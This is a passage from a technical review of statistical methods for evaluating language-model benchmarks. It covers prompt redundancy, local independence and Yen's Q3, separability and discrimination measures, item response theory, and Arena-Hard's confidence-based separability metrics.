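Ailem and colleagues also recalculated the rankings using three schemes that weight prompts unequally based on the clusters, and some models moved by as much as five places. The first scheme keeps only one representative prompt from each cluster. The other two keep every prompt but weight it by its distance from its cluster's representative. One gives more weight to distant prompts, and the other to close ones.

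Using only the representatives gives each cluster equal weight, but it leaves far fewer prompts, so chance affects the ranking more. The two distance schemes don't reduce the influence of large clusters. Each cluster keeps the share of the total weight it had before, so a skill with too many prompts in one cluster still has too much weight. The scheme that favors distant prompts also gives no weight to the representative or to any prompt with the same results. To show that redundancy caused the five-place moves, the study would have needed to compare its rankings with rankings from equally uneven weights assigned at random.

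The study tested 100,000 sets of random weights, with every combination of weights adding up to 1 equally likely. Scores moved by up to 10% on the three benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers and by up to 3% on CNN/Daily Mail. On ANLI, the top two models changed places in about half of the weightings.

Statisticians know this procedure as the Bayesian bootstrap and use it to estimate ordinary sampling error. For a model that passes a share p of n prompts, the standard deviation of the randomly weighted score is

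√(p(1 − p)/(n + 1)).

With 1,200 prompts and a score of 50%, the standard deviation is √(0.25/1,201), or 1.44 percentage points. The highest and lowest of 100,000 random values typically lie about 4.4 standard deviations on either side of the center, so the full range is about 8.8 × 1.44, or 12.7 points. For a model that scores 80%, the range is about 10 points.

So sampling error alone produces a range of roughly the reported size. The formula depends only on the model's score and the number of prompts, so it gives the same result for 1,200 unrelated questions as for 300 questions that each appear four times. The 10% figure therefore can't be evidence of redundancy. The method understates the uncertainty when prompts are redundant. With 300 questions repeated four times, the true sampling error for a score of 50% is √(0.25/300), or 2.9 points, twice the estimate from random weights.

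The reversals on ANLI have a similar explanation. If two models have different results on 20% of the prompts, a lead of two prompts in 1,200 disappears in about 45% of random weightings, and a lead of 12 disappears in about 22%. A reversal rate near half therefore means that the top two models were practically tied before reweighting. Random weights are still a useful check for ties, and Ailem and colleagues are right to recommend using them routinely when comparing models.

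The ANLI dataset includes people's explanations of why a model answered a prompt wrongly. Similarity between these explanations predicted similar model results on ANLI, but similarity between the prompts themselves did not. In one prompt, a model had apparently not added up the games that Naomi Osaka lost over two sets against Serena Williams. In another, a model had mishandled the win-loss record of the California Golden Seals, a hockey team. Both errors were in arithmetic, but the prompts have different subjects, so an embedding of their text would probably miss the connection.

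### Separating redundancy from general ability

Even with a better test, prompts can have correlated results without being redundant. Strong models pass more prompts of nearly every kind than weak ones do, so a question about French history and one about chemistry will have correlated results even though they test different knowledge.

A small example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 50 strong models pass each prompt 80% of the time, and 50 weak models pass each prompt 20% of the time. Prompts 1 and 2 are unrelated, and prompt 3 is a near clone of prompt 1. On each prompt, 40 strong models and 10 weak ones pass.

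| Pair | Strong models that pass both | Weak models that pass both | Ordinary correlation | Correlation after removing ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts 1 and 2 | 32 | 2 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Prompts 1 and 3 | 38 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The unrelated prompts have a correlation of 0.36 only because some models are stronger than others. Among the strong models, 32 of 50 pass both prompts, exactly as expected if each model has an independent 80% chance of passing each one (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). The weak models' results also match independence. Once a model's ability is known, its result on prompt 1 therefore doesn't help predict its result on prompt 2.

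Psychometricians, who study tests and measurement, call this condition local independence. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which validates a physics test, explains that answers to two items should be related only through the student's ability. If the answers are still related after accounting for ability, the items are locally dependent.

The usual measure of local dependence is Yen's Q3. An evaluator fits a statistical model that estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty, then uses these estimates to calculate the chance of a correct answer. Subtracting that chance from the actual result (1 if correct, 0 if not) gives a residual. Q3 is the correlation between the residuals of two items across all test-takers.

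In the example, a strong model that passes has a residual of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and one that fails has a residual of −0.8. A weak model has a residual of 0.8 if it passes and −0.2 if it fails. For prompts 1 and 3, the products of the paired residuals add up to 12 over the 100 models. The squared residuals of each prompt add up to 16, so Q3 is 12/16, or 0.75. For prompts 1 and 2, the products add up to 0, so Q3 is 0.

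*Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of a Moroccan Arabic version*, a study of a nicotine dependence questionnaire, mentions two possible causes of a high Q3. One answer may influence the other, or both items may measure something besides the intended trait. Benchmarks normally give a language model each prompt separately, so one answer can't influence the other. That leaves a shared fact, skill or answer format, or perhaps training data that included both prompts.

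Questions about the same passage are a common source of local dependence. Psychometricians call a group of such questions a testlet. The two MMLU questions about the Chinese emperor's letter belong to one, and a model that misreads the letter may get both wrong. Deleting one would lose information, because they are still different questions. Psychometricians commonly score the testlet as one larger item or fit a statistical model with an extra ability for each testlet. Both methods keep several questions on one passage from counting as fully independent evidence.

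Q3 also needs a cut-off, and conventions vary. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* flags pairs whose Q3 is more than 0.2 above the average for all pairs, following simulations by other researchers. *Development of an exercise programme for balance abilities* uses 0.3 and notes that published cut-offs range from 0.1 to 0.7. The number of models also matters, because roughly a quarter of unrelated pairs would exceed 0.2 by chance with 12 models, the number Ailem and colleagues had for ANLI, but almost none would with several thousand independent models.

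Researchers who find a high Q3 usually read the items before removing any. The quantum computing study found two pairs of questions whose adjusted Q3 was above 0.2 or below -0.2, and kept all four questions because they tested different concepts. *Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument for Functioning*, which concerns women with breast cancer, kept two questions with an adjusted Q3 of 0.70. One asks about numbness at rest and the other about numbness during activity, and a clinician may want to know both. Whether a ranking of language models needs two such questions depends on how much the skill they test should count in the ranking.

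### Local dependence in language model benchmarks

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) calculated Q3 for five benchmarks, using results from about 3,500 to 4,700 language models on each. They first removed prompts that nearly every model passed and prompts that were only weakly related to the total score.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Share of pairs with adjusted Q3 above 0.2 |
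|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 1,306 | 0.2% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 1,045 | 0.8% |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 1.0% |
| ARC (science questions) | 839 | 1.1% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 627 | 2.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well, and that the exceptions probably come from shared templates or overlapping topics. They also note that the average Q3 is close to zero on every benchmark, but this is weak evidence for local independence. The ability estimate absorbs whatever all the prompts have in common, so the average will be near zero even if some groups of prompts are strongly dependent.

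Even when a low percentage of pairs are dependent, a prompt can have several dependent partners because it belongs to many pairs. A prompt in ARC belongs to 838 pairs, so a rate of 1.1% gives it about nine dependent partners on average. In TruthfulQA the average is about 13. These estimates assume that the rates hold across the whole benchmark, and the dependent pairs may well cluster around a few topics. Even so, a group of 14 related prompts would make up over 2% of TruthfulQA, which is enough to affect the order of two models with close scores.

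Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used results from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, to compare six statistical models of how results on six benchmarks are related. They prefer the one with a general factor, which affects every prompt, and a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor is strong, but some pairs of prompts remain related after they remove both kinds of factor. Some of the more flexible statistical models also fit well after they assigned prompts to benchmarks at random, so the benchmark labels explain only part of the dependence.

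The two studies are compatible, because a small share of dependent pairs can still be a persistent feature of a benchmark, and because Hardy and colleagues look for dependence across several benchmarks while Li and colleagues look within each one. They differ in how much they trust the total score. Li and colleagues think the exceptions are limited enough to summarize each benchmark with one ability, while Hardy and colleagues see a threat to using benchmarks as measuring instruments at all. For a ranking, the size and direction of the dependent groups matter more than their existence, and neither the share of dependent pairs nor the presence of leftover correlations measures either directly.

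Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on the leaderboard are modified versions of a few base models. This complicates both analyses. Suppose one base model learned two unrelated facts that others did not, and developers submit 500 variants of it. The questions about those facts will then have correlated residuals. Hardy and colleagues allow for related models in their later analyses, but not explicitly in the one that finds the dependent pairs. Testing one model from each family would give a clearer answer, but the sample would be much smaller.

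Models can also have individual strengths that a single ability score leaves out. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) accounts for these by placing models and prompts on a common map. For a given overall ability and prompt difficulty, a model is more likely to pass the closer it is to the prompt. Prompts that favor the same models therefore lie near each other. These prompts could be repeats of one question or different questions in one specialty, which can only be determined by reading them.

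For small samples, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) has a better way to set the cut-off. It applies Q3 to the criteria in a grading rubric, such as whether an answer mentions a particular risk, with 48 graded answers for each prompt. It estimates the quality of each answer without the two criteria being tested, so dependence between them can't distort the estimate. It then simulates data in which all the criteria are independent and uses the 95th percentile of the absolute value of Q3 as the cut-off. About 5% of pairs will exceed it by chance, which provides a baseline for the number of flagged pairs. The conventional cut-off of 0.2 has no such baseline. An evaluator with 20 or 50 models could use the same procedure on benchmark prompts.

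### Are similar prompts interchangeable?

Collecting results from many models is expensive, so evaluators would like to find redundant prompts from their text alone. This works if prompts with similar text also produce similar results. Kjorvezir and colleagues tested this with 66 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA (difficult science questions), Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions).

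One method selects a subset of prompts that are all at least a fixed distance apart in embedding space. Each discarded prompt was then paired with its nearest neighbor in the subset. If prompts with similar text are redundant, a model that passes one prompt in a pair should usually pass the other.

Neighbors were somewhat alike in difficulty, measured as the share of models that passed. At the 20th-percentile cut-off, their difficulties had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.21 on the four benchmarks, compared with about 0 for random pairs. Difficulty ratings made by people were also correlated between neighbors, at 0.44 for the official ratings in Omni-MATH and 0.22 for the question writers' ratings in GPQA. Neighbors belonged to the same category much more often than random pairs did, for example 95% of the time compared with 37% on GPQA.

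Two prompts of similar difficulty in the same category often have similar results anyway. To account for this, Kjorvezir and colleagues made a control pair for each original pair by replacing the discarded prompt's neighbor with a random, equally difficult prompt from the same category. They counted how often a model had the same result on both prompts in a pair. IFEval has no category labels, so they could not include it.

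| Benchmark | Same result on neighbors | Same result on matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Once category and difficulty were the same, similar text made almost no difference to how often a model had the same result on both prompts in a pair. The gap between neighbors and controls was at most 1.3 percentage points for any of the six embedding models. Models had the same result on both neighbors in 58% to 64% of pairs, whereas interchangeable prompts would give the same result in nearly all pairs. The half-point gap on GPQA is about what would result if one pair in 85 were interchangeable and the rest behaved like the controls.

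The test covers prompts on related topics and gives little evidence on whether near clones, such as two copies of a question that differ by a space, matter. The 20th-percentile cut-off is very loose, and on MMLU-Pro only 59% of the neighbors were in the same category. The method can also discard two near clones together, and each is then paired with a more distant prompt. Tightening the cut-off to the 10th percentile changed little, with gaps of 0.1 to 0.4 points, but this cut-off still counts a tenth of all pairs as close.

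Text similarity does contain some information about model results. In 19 of 24 combinations of embedding model and benchmark, prompts with closer texts had more similar results than difficulty alone predicted, across all pairs of prompts. The correlations were between 0.07 and 0.23 on MMLU-Pro and mostly smaller elsewhere. Kjorvezir and colleagues attribute this to category and difficulty, which the matched test supports. Embeddings may add little at this scale when a benchmark has good category labels, but they can roughly substitute for labels in an unlabeled collection.

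Removing a broad group of similar prompts therefore mostly changes the balance of topics. That may be the aim, but the discarded prompts also provided separate evidence about the models, so removing them makes the estimate for that topic less precise. Giving the whole group less weight while keeping its prompts would correct the balance and retain more of the evidence.

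## Measuring how well a single prompt separates models

A prompt can be unlike every other prompt in a benchmark and still add nothing to a ranking, because every model passes it. Such a prompt has no separability, which Liu and colleagues define as the absolute difference between two models' results on a prompt, averaged over all pairs of models:

separability = (1/M²) × sum over all pairs (i, j) of |result of model i − result of model j|.

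M is the number of models. The sum includes each pair in both orders and each model paired with itself, which adds zero. When a judge compares two answers directly, its verdict, from −1 to +1, replaces the difference.

### Right-or-wrong scoring

Suppose a share p of the models pass a prompt and the rest fail. The difference is 1 for a pair in which one model passes and the other fails, and 0 for every other pair. There are 2 × pM × (1 − p)M pairs of the first kind, and dividing by M² gives

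separability = 2p(1 − p).

This is 0.5 when half the models pass, 0.42 when 70% pass and 0.18 when 90% pass. It is zero when all pass or all fail.

Excluding pairs that compare a model with itself multiplies the result by M/(M − 1). If two of four models pass, four of the six distinct pairs differ, so the value is 0.67 instead of 0.5. The correction doesn't change how prompts rank within one pool of models, but it matters when comparing values from a pool of 5 with values from a pool of 100.

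*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), a system that generates prompts to test safety, security and privacy, measures separability by the variance p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer correctly. The variance peaks at 0.25 and is half the average difference between models, 2p(1 − p), so both measures put right-or-wrong prompts in the same order. With graded scores, the order can differ. If four models score 0, 0, 0 and 1 on one prompt and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 on another, the average difference is larger on the second prompt (0.42 against 0.38), but the variance is larger on the first (0.19 against 0.14). Variance squares each model's distance from the mean, so one outlying model counts for more.

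### Spread and discrimination

Neither measure depends on which models pass. Take four models with abilities 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three prompts that two models pass:

| Models that pass | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 | Separability | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Bottom two | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.89 |
| First and last | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

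All three prompts have the highest possible separability, but only the first helps put the models in the right order. The second pushes them toward the reverse order, and the third has no linear relationship with ability. The prompts differ in discrimination, which is how strongly success on a prompt goes with higher overall ability.

Deniz and colleagues give a harmful request that strong models refuse and weaker ones answer as an example of a highly discriminative prompt. Their formula would give the same value if the weak models refused and the strong ones answered. This reversal could plausibly happen, since they also find that Google's Gemma 3 models become less safe on new adversarial prompts as they get larger, from 93.8% for the smallest to 85.5% for the largest.

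Guessing also produces spread. If no model knows the answer to a four-option question and all of them guess, about a quarter will be right. The separability is then 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.375, which is three-quarters of the maximum even though the spread doesn't reflect any difference in what the models know.

### Item-total correlation

The simplest measure of discrimination is the item-total correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the models' results on one prompt and their total scores on the benchmark. The total scores stand in for the models' true abilities, which are unknown. Because the total includes the prompt itself, the correlation is slightly too high, so many evaluators use the item-rest correlation, which leaves that prompt out of the total.

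Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that the item-total correlation must be positive if one ability drives all the results and a higher ability always means a higher chance of success. Under those conditions, the chances of success on any two prompts rise together, so their results can't have a negative covariance. A prompt's covariance with the total is its own positive variance plus its covariances with the other prompts, so it must be positive.

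A clearly negative correlation therefore means that something in this account is wrong. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) lists four possible faults: a wrong answer key, faulty grading, ambiguous wording, and a prompt that tests something outside the benchmark's subject. If the key is wrong, for example, the grader marks the strong models' correct answers wrong and gives the point to weaker models whose mistake matches the key.

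Grading faults can be more common than wrong answer keys. For one question in GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues found about 30 invalid questions among the first 100 in GSM8K, and 93% of the invalid ones had grading faults. Such faults can severely affect a ranking. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before another team revised the benchmark, and second from the top afterwards.

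GSM8K also allows a direct comparison of spread with discrimination. Human reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, and Truong and colleagues tested how quickly they could find these questions using different measures. Three measures of discrimination, based on a question's correlation with other questions or with the total score, worked much better than the variance in the models' predictions, which measures spread. Experts then read the 50 most suspicious questions by one of the three measures on each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where that measure worked best, 84% of the 50 questions had flaws.

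In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran a larger test with 114 models and about 19,000 prompts from seven benchmarks. Of the 100 prompts with the lowest item-rest correlations, 98% had wrong labels, as did 88% of the lowest 200. A language model, GPT-5.4, judged which labels were wrong, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall result.

A negative correlation is a reason to read the prompt rather than delete it automatically. Land and Bikel point out that weak models may guess at random while stronger ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer. The correlation is then negative even though the answer key is correct, and we can't distinguish this case from a wrong key using the models' results alone.

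The sign of the item-total correlation also depends on what the total measures. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that models that do well at refusing harmful requests tend to do badly at answering harmless requests that only look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. In a benchmark made mostly of harmful requests, a sound prompt that only looks harmful would probably correlate negatively with the total.

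Redundant prompts distort this measure too, because they change the total. In the earlier example with three algebra prompts and one translation prompt, only model B passes the translation prompt. On the algebra prompts, A scores 3 and the other two models score 1 each, so the item-rest correlation of the translation prompt is −0.5. The translation prompt is sound but tests a different skill from the others. Adding one copy of it raises its correlation to 0, and adding a second raises it to 0.5. A prompt can therefore seem to discriminate well only because the benchmark contains many others like it. An evaluator who removes prompts with low correlations from an unbalanced benchmark may well remove those that test skills that already had too little weight.

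### The two-parameter model

The other standard measure comes from item response theory, the source of the statistical models used to calculate Q3. Its two-parameter model gives the chance that a model of ability θ passes a prompt as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty b is the ability at which a model's chance of success is 50%. The slope a, the prompt's discrimination, controls how quickly that chance rises around b. This is the same kind of logistic curve as in Elo and Bradley-Terry, with the prompt as the model's opponent. Evaluators usually fix the scale by giving the models an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Some papers, including *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026), also multiply a by 1.702, so slopes from different papers aren't always comparable.

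How much a prompt reveals about a model's ability depends on how fast P changes with ability and how much chance affects a single result. At ability θ the curve has a steepness of aP(1 − P), and one right-or-wrong result has a variance of P(1 − P). Dividing the squared steepness by the variance gives the prompt's information:

information = a²P(1 − P).

For example, a weak model with an ability of −1 and a strong model with an ability of 1 might each answer two hard prompts. Both prompts have a difficulty of 1, but one has a slope of 1 and the other has a slope of 2.

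| Slope | Weak model's chance | Information about the weak model | Strong model's chance | Information about the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.105 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.071 | 50% | 1.00 |

The steeper prompt gives 14 times as much information about the strong model as about the weak one, which almost always fails it. The standard error of an ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a hundred such prompts, the standard error would be 0.10 for the strong model and 0.38 for the weak one.

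A prompt therefore separates models only when their abilities are near its difficulty. On the steeper prompt, models of ability 0.5 and 1.5 have chances of 27% and 73%, a gap of 46 points. Models of ability −1.5 and −0.5 are just as far apart, but their chances are 0.7% and 4.7%, a gap of 4 points. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which picks prompts to suit each model, notes that a higher slope has only a modest effect on information when a prompt's difficulty is far from the model's ability. As the table shows, a higher slope can even reduce the information, because the steeper curve flattens sooner.

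The variance p(1 − p) that Deniz and colleagues use differs from the P(1 − P) in the information formula, although they describe the two as equivalent. P is one model's chance of success, and p is the share of models in a pool that passed. If every model has a 50% chance of success whatever its ability, the slope is 0 and the prompt gives no information, but p(1 − p) is at its maximum.

The slope also has a disadvantage as a check for faulty prompts. Many fitting procedures, including Takayama and Shimizu's, require the slope a to be positive, so a prompt that weak models pass and strong ones fail gets a slope near zero, just like a prompt unrelated to ability. Item-rest correlation, a simpler measure, found more faults in Land and Bikel's test. Of the 100 prompts with the lowest slopes, 95% had wrong labels, slightly below the 98% for item-rest correlation. For the lowest 200, the shares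 were 72.5% and 88%.

### Noise in judges and models

Separability averages absolute differences, so random errors do not cancel out. Suppose two models are equally good and a judge picks the winner by flipping a coin. Each verdict is +1 or −1, so its absolute value is always 1, and after one verdict the two models seem as far apart as possible.

Averaging several verdicts before taking the absolute value reduces the error slowly, since quadrupling the number of verdicts only roughly halves it. If the verdicts are coin flips scored +1 or −1, the expected absolute value of their average is 0.27 with eight verdicts and still 0.08 with 100. Prompts that are hard to judge can therefore rank among those that appear to separate models most.

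An evaluator can avoid this bias by asking for two independent verdicts on each pair and multiplying them. For two equal models, the product is +1 as often as −1, so it averages 0. For unequal models, the average estimates the square of the true difference. This corrects only for random errors. A judge that always picks the longer answer would give the same verdict twice, and the prompt would seem to separate models that differ only in answer length.

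Right-or-wrong scores have noise as well, because a language model can pass a prompt on one attempt and fail it on the next. If p is now the average of the models' chances of success, the variance splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of the models' chances + average of P(1 − P).

The first part of the variance comes from real differences between models, and the second comes from chance. If half the models always pass a prompt and the other half always fail it, the parts are 0.25 and 0. If every model passes half the time, they are 0 and 0.25. The two prompts have the same expected variance in a single run, but in a second run the same models would pass the first prompt again, while a new random set of about half the models would pass the second.

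Repeated runs are therefore worth doing when the results vary a lot. Takayama and Shimizu caution that they don't replace a larger pool of models. Asking one model the same question 20 times gives a precise estimate of that model's chance of success, but the precision of a prompt's slope depends mainly on the number of distinct models.

### Dependence on the pool of models

A prompt's separability depends on which models answer it. Suppose strong models always pass a prompt and weak ones always fail. In a pool of 50 strong and 50 weak models, its separability is 0.5. With 10 strong and 90 weak models it is 0.18, and with only strong models it is 0. As models improve, easy prompts lose separability and prompts that every model used to fail begin to gain it.

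*SSP-Bench* measures separability on a pool of open models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, then uses the resulting prompts to rank models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The composition of the pool matters because a prompt that separates a model with half a billion parameters from one with 70 billion may get the same result from every leading model. Keeping the two groups separate prevents the evaluator from choosing prompts that happen to suit the models in the ranking, but the models in the pool should be close in ability to those being ranked.

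Near copies of a model distort separability much as near copies of a prompt distort a ranking. If two of four models pass a prompt, its separability is 0.5. If we add six variants of a model that passed, and they pass too, then eight of ten models pass and the separability falls to 0.32, although the original four models have not changed. Land and Bikel reduced this problem by choosing their 114 models so that no two had results correlated at 0.8 or more. They still think the effective number of independent models is below 114. Liu and colleagues' own rating method uses weights from the equilibrium of a game instead of an equal average over pairs.

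*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a public collection of results in which the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. With 12 independent models, a prompt unrelated to ability has about a one-in-twenty chance of a correlation beyond ±0.58 with a separate measure of ability. With 100 models, that threshold falls to ±0.20. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations to find invalid questions.

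### Stability on other models

Prompts differ in discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 language models. Within each benchmark, the slopes varied about tenfold, and statistical tests rejected equal slopes on all eight.

Estimating the slope of a single prompt is much harder. The same team randomly split the models into two halves and fitted the slopes separately in each. The 25 prompts with the highest slopes in the first half kept, on average, only 28% of their estimated slope in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests.

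Part of the drop is a selection effect, since the highest estimates tend to be the ones most inflated by chance. The fitting procedure makes the drop larger. In the four-model example, the prompt that only the top two models pass separates them perfectly from the bottom two. A steeper curve always fits such a result better, so the estimated slope grows without limit. Perfect separation becomes more likely as the number of models falls.

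In *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, a Stanford course project, Ramprasath reports median slopes of 1.12 to 2.38 on six benchmarks, with 42 to 91 models each, but a few prompts had slopes above 100. Because information rises with the square of the slope, a prompt with a slope of 100 has an information of 2,500 at its own difficulty, compared with 1.4 for a slope of 2.38. By this measure, it is nearly 1,800 times as informative. Ramprasath treats the steepest prompts as the most diagnostic and finds that, on a 565-question selection from MMLU, 5% of the questions reproduce the full ranking with a Spearman correlation of 0.96. But Ramprasath chose and tested the questions on the same models, so the result may not carry over to new ones.

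Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used priors to reduce the problem. The priors pull extreme estimates toward typical values unless the data strongly support the extremes. The share of discrimination that the top 25 prompts kept rose to 68% and 76%. They then selected prompts using three-quarters of the models and tested them on the remaining quarter. The selected prompts predicted those models' full scores with less error than random sets of the same size did.

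Results from translated benchmarks are less encouraging, because translation seems to change which questions discriminate between models. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models the same questions in up to 11 languages, using Global MMLU and MGSM, a translated set of math word problems. Question difficulty rankings in two languages had an average Spearman correlation of 0.48 on MGSM and 0.47 on Global MMLU. For discrimination rankings, the average was about 0.10 on both. Within a language, estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well, so small samples probably don't explain most of the disagreement between languages.

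Dhar and colleagues also tested discrimination on new models. They fitted the slopes and difficulties on 80% of the models, chose the most informative half of the questions, and compared the remaining models' ranking on that half with their ranking on the full set. The table shows the median Spearman correlations within a language.

| How they chose half the questions | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
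| By difficulty alone | 0.970 | 0.932 |
| By difficulty and slope | 0.953 | 0.831 |
| At random | about 0.96 | about 0.70 |

Using the slopes made the agreement worse on both benchmarks. The chosen questions still did better than random ones on Global MMLU, but not on MGSM. The comparison is slightly biased against choosing by slope, because the full ranking includes the questions that discriminate badly, and a subset that orders models more accurately could agree with it less. The study also covers only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Even so, it gives little support for choosing prompts by slope when the slopes are estimated from about 80 models.

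Difficulty is easier to estimate, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) re-estimated difficulty with each of 12 models left out in turn, and the new estimates had average correlations of at least 0.97 with the originals. Each new fit used 11 of the original 12 models, so close agreement was likely. Difficulty estimates can also fail when a prompt discriminates poorly between models. Takayama and Shimizu calculate difficulty by dividing by the slope, so a slope near zero can make the result very large.

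An evaluator can check whether a pool of test-takers is large enough. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), which applies item response theory to coding agents, cites a finding by Jiang and colleagues that 30 test-takers are too few to recover the properties of prompts well. They advise simulating results from the fitted model with the same number of test-takers, then fitting the model again to the simulated results. If the second fit doesn't recover the slopes used in the simulation, the slopes estimated from the real results aren't reliable.

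## Measuring how well a whole benchmark separates models

A ranking can be uncertain even when most of its prompts separate models well. Another set of similar prompts would give slightly different scores, and two models with close scores might change places. The separability of a benchmark is the share of model pairs that it can order with statistical confidence, so it depends on both the precision of the scores and the gaps between them.

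### Separability with Confidence

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, introduced Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. To evaluate it, they proposed a measure called Separability with Confidence, which takes three steps:

1. Draw 500 prompts at random from the benchmark's own 500, putting each one back after drawing it. Some prompts then appear several times and others not at all. Calculate every model's score on this sample.
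2. Repeat the draw 100 times. The range that holds the middle 95% of a model's scores is its confidence interval.
3. Count the pairs of models whose intervals do not overlap, and divide by the number of pairs.

Statisticians call the first two steps bootstrapping. A model's score on Arena-Hard is its win rate against an older model, GPT-4-0314, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Four of the models had these results:

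| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.3 | 77.2 to 81.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 77.3 to 80.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.9 | 72.4 to 76.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.0 | 69.9 to 74.5 |

The first two intervals overlap, and so do the last two. The other four pairs have separate intervals, so the separability for this group is 4/6, or 67%.

The main comparison used 20 leading models from April 2024, which form 190 pairs. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs, and MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark, separated 22.6%. Some of that gap comes from MT-Bench's smaller size. It has 160 prompts per model, and intervals shrink with the square root of the number of prompts, so even 160 prompts of the same quality as Arena-Hard's would give intervals about 1.8 times as wide as Arena-Hard's.

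### Is the order right?

Separability doesn't depend on which model ranks higher, so Li, Chiang and colleagues added two measures that compare the benchmark with a reference ranking, in this case Chatbot Arena's.

Agreement with Confidence compares two rankings by averaging a score over all pairs of models. A pair scores 1 if both rankings separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking does not separate them.

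The Pair Rank Brier Score uses the resampled scores to estimate, for each pair of models, the probability that one is better than the other. It then averages the squared difference between that probability and the reference result (1 or 0) over all pairs, so lower is better. If the better model is given a 90% chance, the squared difference is 0.01, and if it is given a 60% chance, the squared difference is 0.16. Giving those same chances to the worse model produces squared differences of 0.81 and 0.36. A benchmark that gave every pair even odds would score 0.25.

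| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per model | 500 | 800 | 160 |
| Separability with Confidence | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with Confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Pair Rank Brier Score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

MT-Bench ranked the models in nearly the right order, as its Spearman correlation shows. Its agreement is low mostly because it could not separate some pairs of models, not because it ranked pairs incorrectly.

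The agreement figures for Arena-Hard and MT-Bench don't quite fit the definition of agreement. A pair of models that the benchmark fails to separate scores 0, so the average over all pairs can't be higher than the benchmark's separability, but both figures are. The averages probably cover fewer pairs, perhaps only those that Chatbot Arena separates. They are still useful for comparing the three benchmarks.

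A benchmark can also separate models confidently but put them in the wrong order. In a test with one judgment per prompt, two random sets of 500 Chatbot Arena prompts separated 74.7% and 76.3% of model pairs, not far below Arena-Hard's 80.5%. Their Spearman correlations with the human ranking were only 0.647 and 0.725, compared with 0.947 for Arena-Hard. Their Brier scores were 0.215 and 0.162, so the worse set's predictions were hardly better than even odds. Changing the judge from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 3 70B had a similar effect. Arena-Hard's separability fell only to 81.6%, but its Spearman correlation dropped from 0.932 to 0.705.

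Writing style alone can produce a difference large enough to count as separation. When Li, Chiang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to explain things in as much detail as possible, its Arena-Hard score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. Confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend less than 3 points either side of the score, so the two versions would count as separable even though they are the same model. After a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7.

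### Measures based on spread

Some measures of separability use only the spread of the scores, without confidence intervals. In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) use the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the models' scores from their mean. Their program tries to increase this quantity, among others, when it generates a benchmark. They want the scores spread out because a little noise can reverse the order of two models with similar scores. However, the formula doesn't measure the noise, so a gap of 5 points counts the same on 30 prompts as on 3,000.

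The discriminability score, from Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, is

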